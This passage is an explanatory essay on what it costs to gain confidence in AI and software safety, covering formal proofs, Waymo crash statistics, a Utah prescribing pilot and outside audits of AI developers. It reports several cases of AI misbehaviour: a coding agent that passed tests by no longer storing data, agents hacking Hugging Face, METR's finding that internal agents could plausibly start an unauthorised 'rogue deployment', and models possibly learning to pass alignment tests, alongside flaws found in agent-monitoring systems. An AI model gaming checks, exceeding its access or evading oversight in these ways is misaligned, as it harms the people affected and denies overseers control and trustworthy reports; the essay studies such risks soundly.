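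Far larger proofs appeared later in 2026. Anthropic had dozens of copies of its Claude model write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a job that mathematicians had expected to take years. It took 11 days and about six billion output tokens, which would cost about $300,000 at an illustrative price of $50 per million. The proof is 13 million lines long. A smaller job, formalizing a well-known theorem about sums of three primes, took three days and only three personal Claude subscriptions.

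In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the length of the proofs as about 180 million lines and adds that the work found hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed. Claude converted existing tests into specifications, so people did not have to write new ones. The resulting claims are narrower than those for seL4, and a library could satisfy them and still return wrong answers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they establish that the code will not crash when entered at 239 particular points, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modeled processor and operating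 system.

Companies report large time savings on their own projects. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speedup over manual work in translating verified material from one proof language to another. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found that verifying the mathematics of one of the company's papers took one to two times as long as writing the paper, and that it exposed a real bug. The developers chose these projects and reported the results themselves, so their accounts probably overstate the time saved on an average project.

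If a 350-fold speedup applied to seL4, the 11 person-years of kernel-specific proof would shrink to about 11 days. Writing the main specification, which took four months, would then take ten times as long as the proof.

### Checking what was proved

People still have to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

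Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem takes skilled labor, and the amount depends on the length of the definitions, not of the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the check took little labor because a program could compare the statement with one that experts had already written. Other statements take far longer to read. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

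Software specifications leave more room for error because they describe what somebody wants. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. That guarantee is valuable, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Lorica also recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing data. The database passed every test, and it would also have passed a proof based on a specification that did not mention storage.

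Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that cheaper proofs have moved the bottleneck to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells expertise in these areas, but the mathematical cases support their conclusion.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof from software to the effects of AI systems in the world. The approach combines a world model that describes how actions lead to consequences, a safety specification that defines which consequences are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on a probability, such as a chance of harm below one in a million.

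For the dosing assistant, the world model would have to describe how the body processes paracetamol, what else users have taken and how they act on advice. The specification might be that nobody's liver is damaged. A proof would then cover every conversation the world model allows.

Critics object that nobody can prove the world model or the specification correct. Mathematics can derive consequences from a description of the liver, but only observation can show that the description is accurate. Shaw argues that much of what people need from a system is tacit, so they may not notice a requirement until something violates it. She describes a chemical plant that moved its operators into a central control room to make the instruments easy to monitor. The operators could no longer notice the smells and changes of sound that had warned them of trouble, which nobody had thought to list as requirements.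 She also uses the security company CrowdStrike to show how the boundary of what gets checked can be drawn in the wrong place. In July 2024 a faulty configuration file from the company disabled 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike had validated its code months before but did not treat the file as code. A proof about the code that assumed well-formed files would have remained valid throughout the outage.

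Defenders of the proposal reply that the world model need not be exact, because it can allow for every outcome that experts consider possible. People can also read and criticize an explicit model, which they cannot do with the weights of a neural network. A monitor can compare events with the model's predictions and switch the system to a safe mode when they diverge.

Each reply has some merit but also limits. If a cautious model of the dosing assistant's users allows that any of them might already have taken the daily maximum without mentioning it, the only provably safe advice is to take nothing. A monitor helps only if it detects the divergence before harm occurs, which is easier with a drone drifting off course than with a patient at home. Open criticism can reduce doubt about a model, but it can't by itself show that the remaining error is below one in a million.

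Even with a formal proof, the claims in the world model can need as much evidence as testing the system directly. Suppose the model for a dosing assistant includes the claim that an approved dose seriously harms fewer than one patient in a million. Supporting that claim by observation alone, at 95% confidence, takes records of three million patients without a case of serious harm. The number of records needed still grows as 1/p, where p is the harm rate to be ruled out, but the records are now about the drug rather than the assistant. This can still save money, because records for a common drug may already exist and every dosing assistant can use them. No comparable records exist for claims about how millions of people will respond to a new AI system, so the critics have the stronger argument there.

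### Claims that proof can make cheaper

Proof saves the most where the requirement can be stated briefly, the system rarely changes and failures have serious consequences. For example, engineers could prove that a calculator that adds up doses never approves more than 1,000 mg of paracetamol at once or 4,000 mg in a day, given the amounts entered. If the assistant had to send every dose through the calculator, evaluators would no longer need millions of tests of the arithmetic, but they would still have to test how often the language model misreads a message and enters the wrong amount.

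Limits on what an AI agent can access are another candidate for formal verification. A verified kernel can block a program from reading a file it has no permission to open, whether that program is a text editor or an agent running a very capable model. The proof does not depend on how the model works, so it still holds when the model is replaced. It does assume that permissions are set correctly and the hardware is sound, and it does not protect against an agent that misuses a file it is allowed to read. A proof also gives assessors one of the few good reasons to start with high confidence that a component has no faults, so they need less evidence from its operation.

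Formal verification is much less useful for showing that a language model's free-form advice is harmless. Language models are far larger than exact methods can handle, and nobody has a short definition of harmless advice. Cheaper AI-written proofs do little to solve either problem. A developer can make less of the system depend on such a claim, but has to use tests and red-teaming to support the part that still does.

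## Evidence from driverless cars and staged medical use

A developer can also release a system and count how often it fails in use. The best-documented attempt to show AI safety this way comes from driverless cars. US regulators require companies to report crashes, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. Outsiders can therefore calculate Waymo's crash rate, which requires both numbers.

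### How many miles a claim takes

In 2016, when Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how many miles would be enough. The two researchers, from the policy institute RAND, took as their benchmark the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They applied the zero-failure formula with each mile as one test. For 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher than the human one, the cars must drive

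n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death.

Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving, because testers have to tell two similar death rates apart. If H is the human rate and A is the improvement as a fraction, the RAND formula comes to

n ≈ 6.2 · (1 − A) / (A² · H)

The 6.2 comes from requiring 95% confidence and an 80% chance that a fleet with improvement A will pass. Because A is squared, demonstrating half the improvement takes more than four times as many miles.

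| Claim about the death rate, at 95% confidence | Miles | Time for 100 test cars | Time at 200 million miles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.4 years |
| Known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 44 years |
| Lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11.3 billion | 518 years | 57 years |
| Lower than the human rate, if it is truly 5% lower | 215 billion | Nearly 10,000 years | About 1,100 years |

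The third column assumes that the cars drive day and night at 25 miles an hour. The last column uses Waymo's recent pace. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports a total of just over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and the company added about 50 million in the next three months.

One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why RAND had assumed only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But Kalra and Paddock were asking about evidence gathered before release, and few companies could afford that many cars before they had paying customers.

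The formula for improvements is unreliable when deaths are few. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes models from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small counts. For a fleet with 90% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula gives 70 million miles. That can't be enough, since even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives 435 million miles with at most one death, a test that the fleet with 90% fewer deaths would pass 92% of the time.

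### What Waymo's record supports

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Difference |
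|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 180 | About 1,020 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 440 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect even a 20% improvement in the rate of reported injuries, so Waymo has driven more than enough miles to support its claim about injuries.

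Waymo chose its own methods, though it has published them in a peer-reviewed journal. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), funded by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides an outside check. Driverless-car companies have to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report to the police, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. About 22% met this standard. Over 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that met this standard per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

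The labor this check requires grows with the number of crashes, and Teoh and colleagues call the method unsustainable as fleets expand. They want regulators to collect the data in a form that researchers can analyze immediately. That would move some of the work of assurance to companies and the government.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of driverless cars in the period they studied. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. (This is about twice RAND's rate, partly because it counts each vehicle in a crash and leaves out freeways.) At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would have 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and none about a third of the time. The absence of fatal crashes over that distance is therefore only weak evidence that Waymo's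 cars are safer than human drivers in this respect.

At the same human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths, and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Any fatal crashes it identified would be among the three in the last row of the table. If all three were fatal, a fleet with the human rate would have that few or fewer 15% of the time. If at most one was fatal, the chance of a result that low would be less than 2%. The comparison is rough because the human rate is not adjusted for the streets where Waymo drives most.

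These figures do not include a later death in Dallas, which is not one of the five areas compared. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes an August 2026 crash in which another vehicle struck a pedestrian, who was thrown into the path of an empty Waymo car. If Waymo added Dallas to the comparison, it could not leave this crash out merely because another driver caused it, since the human figures also include crashes regardless of fault. One more injury crash among 180 changes little, but under the zero-failure formula a first death raises the required mileage from 275 million to 435 million.

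Waymo's researchers also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with a simulated Waymo car. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Such tests cost far less than driving millions of miles, but their results depend on how accurate the simulator is and cover only the kinds of crash that human drivers have.

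### The comparison group

The choice of human benchmark can change the result more than another hundred million miles of driving would. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Compared with RAND's national figure of 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, Waymo would look barely better than average. The local benchmark is a better match because the national figure counts injured people instead of vehicles in crashes, includes freeways and rural roads, and omits unreported injuries. But the local benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the 82% difference depends partly on where Waymo chooses to operate.

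The human group also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. No equally good comparison exists with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

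Empty cars could also make the injury figures look better than they should. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in reportable crashes had nobody inside. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in crashes with airbag deployment is also 82%. Empty cars therefore probably explain only a small part of the difference in injuries.

### Software updates and failures that nobody counted

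Waymo combines the miles driven by every version of its software. It argues that studies of other safety technologies also combine different products, and that dividing the record would weaken the statistics. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Fortune that constant changes to the cars and software make firm conclusions difficult (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

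Updates do the most damage to claims about rare failures, which take the longest to support. Suppose a major update meant that only the latest 50 million miles counted. Human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo, at its average rate, about 34. That difference would still easily support the claim about injuries. But human drivers would have only about one fatal crash, so almost all the evidence about deaths would be lost.

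Some failures never enter the record because nobody was hurt. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reports that Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin at least 19 times in one school year. In December 2025 the company recalled more than 3,000 cars to update their software. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes another case on January 12, 2026, in which a remote assistant in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt and the car drove past a bus whose stop arms were still out, without a crash. The remote staff are therefore part of the system being tested, so a change in their training or workload could alter the failure rate even if the software stays the same.

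On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo said the latest ones caused no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

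The ban does not contradict the 82% figure. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its freeway mileage is still small, and it counts crashes, not entries into closed lanes. The regulator was worried about workers in those lanes, and 271 million miles of crash data contain almost no information about the risk to them. A developer who relies on counting has to decide in advance which events to count, and can discover that one was left out only after the failure has begun.

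### Utah's prescribing pilot

Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules that change as evidence arrives. Utah is trying this approach in medicine. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot that began that October, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system chooses from a short list of products applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterward, and after that a doctor checks a weekly sample.

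If the doctor finds no errors, the zero-failure formula gives these bounds at 95% confidence:

| Prescriptions reviewed without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first stage is mainly a safeguard, because the doctor can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. It is weak evidence of the system's reliability. A system that makes a mistake in 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of handling the first 100 cases without a mistake. It would then make about 12 mistakes among the next 400 patients, who receive their treatment before anyone checks it.

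Progress slows once the doctor checks only a sample of cases. At 20 cases a week, supporting a bound of 0.1% would take almost two and a half more years, and the company would probably update the system in that time. The doctor can also miss errors, and missing half of them would double the bounds after 100 and 500 cases to about 6% and 1.2%. Reviewing only the decision would not reveal a bad skin reaction that appears weeks later.

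These bounds would be far too loose for the dosing assistant, where one wrong answer might lead to liver damage. They are more reasonable for acne creams because the harm from a mistake is usually mild and the patient can stop using the product. Utah made weak evidence acceptable by limiting what the system can prescribe, which costs much less than reviewing thousands more cases.

### What evidence from use costs

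Evidence from use solves two problems that would be expensive to handle in a laboratory. The cases come from the true operational profile, at least for the present customers and places, so nobody has to guess what people will ask or where they will want to go. Customers also pay for the tests, and a company that had to pay for them itself would probably stop much sooner. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week and drives over four million miles, so in less than six weeks it covers the distance that RAND's 100 test cars would have covered in a year.

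The public bears risk during testing. By the rule of three, the number of tests needed multiplied by the failure probability to be ruled out is about three. A fleet that only just matches the human death rate would therefore cause about three deaths, on average, in the 275 million miles it takes to rule out a higher rate. A stricter limit takes more testing to support, but a system right at the limit would still cause about three failures on average during that testing, whether the limit is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

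Much of the risk of gathering evidence on driverless cars replaces the risk of human driving, because most passengers would otherwise have traveled in a car with a human driver. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If that is right, gathering the evidence has prevented injuries that would have happened if Waymo had waited for stronger proof. But nobody could be sure of this at the start, and many of the people exposed to the risk never chose to take part. The NTSB is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a pedestrian, a student who reported minor injuries.

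A single failure can also end a company's driverless program before it has collected enough evidence to show that such failures are rare. Teoh and colleagues recall that Uber's program shut down after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

Some failures are so harmful that even three would be far too many. Suppose a developer wants to show that a chatbot gives decisive help with a biological weapon in fewer than one in a billion conversations. A very popular service could hold the necessary three billion conversations within days, at almost no extra cost. But if the true rate were one in a billion, about three people would have received that help. The developer might still have recorded no failures, because an attack that revealed them could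 come months later.

Developers can instead watch for warning signs, such as partly successful jailbreaks. California did something similar when it acted after driverless cars drove into closed lanes, before anyone was hurt. Warning signs are more common than disasters, so evidence about them accumulates faster. But to use their frequency to set an upper limit on how often disasters happen, developers need to know how often a warning sign leads to a disaster. They can't learn this from records of use if the disaster has never happened.

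## Prices and durations of outside audits of AI developers

Most evidence about a frontier AI system comes from its developer or depends on the developer's cooperation. Outside auditors can check this evidence, but they rarely publish what their work costs. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), gives the fullest set of estimates but describes them as loose and very uncertain.

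| Level | Duration | Main access | Expected readiness | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Already in use | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of training logs, full safety cases, staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
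| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant records, with continuous monitoring | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections of hardware and buildings | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal's dates for the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, depended on large investments beginning soon. It gives one price for both levels, although it calls AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

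### What auditors do at each level

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, do limited red-teaming and interview a few key staff. They can discover that a model writes working attack code under standard tests, or that its safeguards plainly differ from the company's description. They take most of the company's statements on trust, so they would miss a capability that takes unusual skill to draw out and could not find a system that the company has not mentioned.

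AAL-2 auditors check more for themselves. They repeat some of the company's evaluations to see whether it ran them as described, and they compare statistical signatures of the models' outputs to confirm that the audited model is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. The auditors still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

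At AAL-3, auditors may examine any system or decision. They watch major training runs as they happen and check the company's use of computing hardware against its declared projects, so they should detect a large secret training run. A company could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is meant to address this with several independent teams, short-notice inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and the destruction of sample chips to look for hidden changes. This level is modeled on arms control, and the proposal suggests that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. Auditors could still miss a method of evasion that none of them had thought of.

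### Fewer assumptions at the same failure probability

At higher assurance levels, auditors leave fewer assumptions untested. None of the levels specifies a failure probability, and an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

Suppose auditors put 3,000 questions to the dosing assistant and see no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, they can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. At AAL-1, this bound applies to whichever version the developer supplied. An AAL-2 auditor who confirms that patients use the same version can claim the same bound, with less reason to doubt that it applies. If total doubt about the claim falls from 20% to 5% without more testing, the worst-case chance of failure on the next use also falls from about 20% to about 5%, according to the formula of Bloomfield and colleagues.

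Higher levels also cover more of the company. An accurate audit of one product can still give a misleading picture of its developer, because developers run many models at once, including internal versions with wider permissions than the public one. Changing a filter or connecting a new tool can also alter the risk even when the model stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that conclusions lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true.

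The estimated prices would cover little of the testing needed to show that failures are very rare. At the illustrative $10 for an attempt that uses ten million tokens, an auditor who spent an entire $600,000 AAL-1 budget on hacking tests could afford 60,000 attempts. If every attempt failed, the upper bound on the chance of success would be one in 20,000. A bound of one in a million would require $30 million, far more than the estimated price of a year of auditing at the highest level.

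### METR's compute bill

In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to METR's text, reposted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. METR used about $400,000 of API credits in that time, a rare figure for actual spending. It estimates that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost over $10 million.

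At an illustrative $100 an hour, three people working eight-hour days for six days would cost $14,400, less than 4% of the compute bill. This excludes the time spent preparing and writing the report, but even ten times as much labor would cost less than the compute.

Compute costs so much because AI agents leave very long records. A run of ten million tokens contains roughly 7.5 million words, which would take a person about 500 hours to read. A model can read it for $10 at $1 per million tokens, so searching 40,000 such runs once for signs of deception would cost $400,000. Asking a second question may mean reading them again, and checking the first answers with another model adds to the cost. The number of runs depends on how heavily the company uses its agents, which an auditor cannot control.

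The list price of credits includes the developer's profit margin, so a developer that supplies them free gives up less than that price, unless it is short of computing capacity and has to turn customers away.

A 2026 theft suggests that METR ordinarily uses more than a few thousand dollars of AI credits a week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes how an intruder used a stolen key for three weeks. METR found the intruder's use hard to distinguish from legitimate evaluations. If its usual spending were only a few thousand dollars a week, it would probably have noticed an extra $200,000 a week much sooner.

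METR's estimate for the two-month investigation is at least 17 times the top of the AAL-1 range and ten times the starting price of AAL-2. The work differs, since an AAL-1 auditor tests one system for known dangers, while METR tried to reconstruct what many agents had done and why. Still, an AAL-2 auditor examining a company's internal agents as thoroughly could easily spend more on compute than the proposal allows for the whole audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects automation to lower costs over time, but says auditors may need more computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel the savings. Falling AI prices would help only if the volume of records grew more slowly than prices fell.

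METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work, including risk assessment, could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. The two-month investigation would cost more than twice that. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough for at most seven such investigations if it did nothing else.

### Cheap searches that found flaws

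Some outside reviews have cost far less in labor. The figures below again assume $100 an hour and eight-hour days, and exclude compute.

| Review | People and time | Approximate labor cost |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's safety case on covert scheming | Six people, one day a week for three months | $62,000 |
| Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents | One person for three weeks | $12,000 |
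| OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents | Two people for three weeks | $24,000 |

METR reports that both reviews of monitoring systems, in March and October 2026, found several new vulnerabilities. Such reviews are probably among the cheapest ways for a company to learn that its defenses are flawed. But finding several vulnerabilities in three weeks also suggests that others remain. Supporting a claim that few remain would take a much longer search, as it does with jailbreaks.

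### How much confidence the reviews produced

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to a range of non-public information. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, but it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

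In October 2026 METR examined part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report and described their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were less impressed by the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

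Confidently demonstrating that risk is low costs more than making a best guess that it is low. The October review provides only a best guess. The review shows that the report lacked the evidence for a confident demonstration, which a reader might need if the possible harm is irreversible. Paying more reviewers to read the same report would not have produced that evidence.

The claims under review have no numbers either. In its headings, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls one form of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and the expected harm from another "low". If the company takes "very unlikely" to mean one in twenty and a reader takes it to mean one in a thousand, their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of fifty even though both accept the claim.

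Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to concentrate on verifying such claims. Cotra, who took part in the OpenAI investigation, thinks that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. For instance, models may have learned during training to do well on alignment tests. Cotra thinks outsiders should instead produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can. AAL-style audits would still be useful for factual matters, such as whether a company followed its own release procedure. An AAL-2 audit can establish that with some confidence, but it does not show whether the procedure makes anyone safer.

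### The access of embedded evaluators

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a team of six METR staff employee-like access, which it likens to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the team's reports. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

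Six full-time evaluators at $100 an hour would cost about $1.2 million a year. Adding compute could easily bring the total to the several million dollars that *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates for AAL-3. The access resembles AAL-3 in some ways, but AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors, payment from a source other than the audited company, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports.

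The first results appeared on November 5 in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators had a private version of the report and extensive other data. They agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The October reviewers had studied a different risk, so comparing the two reviews cannot reveal how much the extra access improved the assessment.

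Outside readers got only part of the improvement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The lightweight October review had no redactions. METR could say openly which of its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, which is more than readers of a company's own report usually get. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers could not judge METR's choice among them. Deeper access can therefore make the evaluator much more confident while everyone else has to take more on trust.

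Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR has earned that trust, arguing that it is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that it shares a research center with some employees of AI companies and that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the objection. The comparison with bank examiners remains weak because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings, such as the plausible crossing of the threshold, counts in its favor, but an evaluator that can lose its access may still hesitate to publish harsher ones. The absence of bad news from METR is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from an examiner with legal powers.

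### Delay as a cost

Delaying a release for an audit can cost a developer far more than the audit's fees. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion of revenue a year, holding it back for a three-week evaluation postpones about $58 million of that revenue, roughly a hundred times the top AAL-1 price. The loss could be smaller, since the company also saves the cost of serving those customers, or larger, if they sign up with a competitor. The evaluation causes no delay if it can be finished while engineers are still preparing the product for release. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep evaluations short.

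A short audit limits what evaluators can learn, even with ample funding. They can run many tests in parallel, but they need the results of one round to design the next, and they need time to notice when a test has gone wrong. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so a company that releases models every few months must either wait for the audit to finish or publish conclusions about a model it has already replaced.

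Reviews done after a release don't delay it, but their findings come late. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's risk report about 14 and 16 weeks after July 15, the date of the models they covered. This delay does little harm for matters that change slowly, such as who may approve a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests examining such matters once or twice a year. It recommends a new review for each major release or training run, and automated monitoring for behavior that can change daily.

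Developers have also begun to delay training. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would start training its next large model in January, at least six weeks later than planned. If that delayed a model that would earn $1 billion a year by six weeks, it would postpone about $115 million of revenue, more than ten times METR's minimum estimate of the cost of a rigorous two-month investigation.

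Most of this cost should not appear on an assurance cost curve. Amodei's stated aim was to improve security and alignment, so only the weeks that staff or evaluators spend checking whether the improvements worked would count as assurance. The same applies to Anthropic's pause in releasing new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, to improve safety. The cost of those slowdowns is also mainly a safety cost.

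Another measure in the November announcement comes closer to trading time for assurance. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable. The wait gives people time to find problems while the model can do less harm, but it increases confidence only if they use that time to look for them.

The length of a delay can also overstate how much progress a company gives up. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, probably in part because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay.

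### Why these prices do not yet make a curve

An AAL-2 audit is estimated to cost at least 1.7 times as much as an AAL-1 audit at the top of the AAL-1 price range, and at least 3.3 times as much as one at the bottom. These multiples don't give the price of a fixed amount of extra confidence, because the levels are ranks that don't measure how far apart they are, and auditors at AAL-2 examine more of the company as well as examining it more closely. A company with twenty systems might pay more for AAL-2 than a company with one, for the same confidence in each conclusion.

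The estimates also come from a single source. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the work, but they also want companies to adopt audits, which may make low prices attractive to them, and they would be among those paid for the audits. METR's two figures are also limited, because one is an actual bill and the other a forecast. The forecast is at least 25 times the bill for about ten times as many days. Without a measure of how much more METR would know after two months, nobody can tell whether additional confidence gets more or less expensive.

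A serious outside investigation that uses models to read agents' records costs at least hundreds of thousands of dollars, and compute can account for most of that. A regulator that budgeted only for auditors' salaries would run short of money within days.

Developers and auditors could learn much more by planting flaws for audit teams to find. A developer might hide 20 known problems in its systems and records, from a disabled filter to an undeclared training run, and let separate teams search with different budgets and access. If a team with AAL-1 access found 8 and a team with AAL-2 access found 16, the more expensive audit would have cut the share of missed problems from 60% to 20%. Ten such trials, half at each level, would cost roughly $6.5 million to $8 million at the lowest AAL-2 price, less than METR's estimate for one rigorous investigation. The planted flaws would have to resemble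 real ones, and a company trying to deceive its auditors would hide problems more carefully than one running a test.

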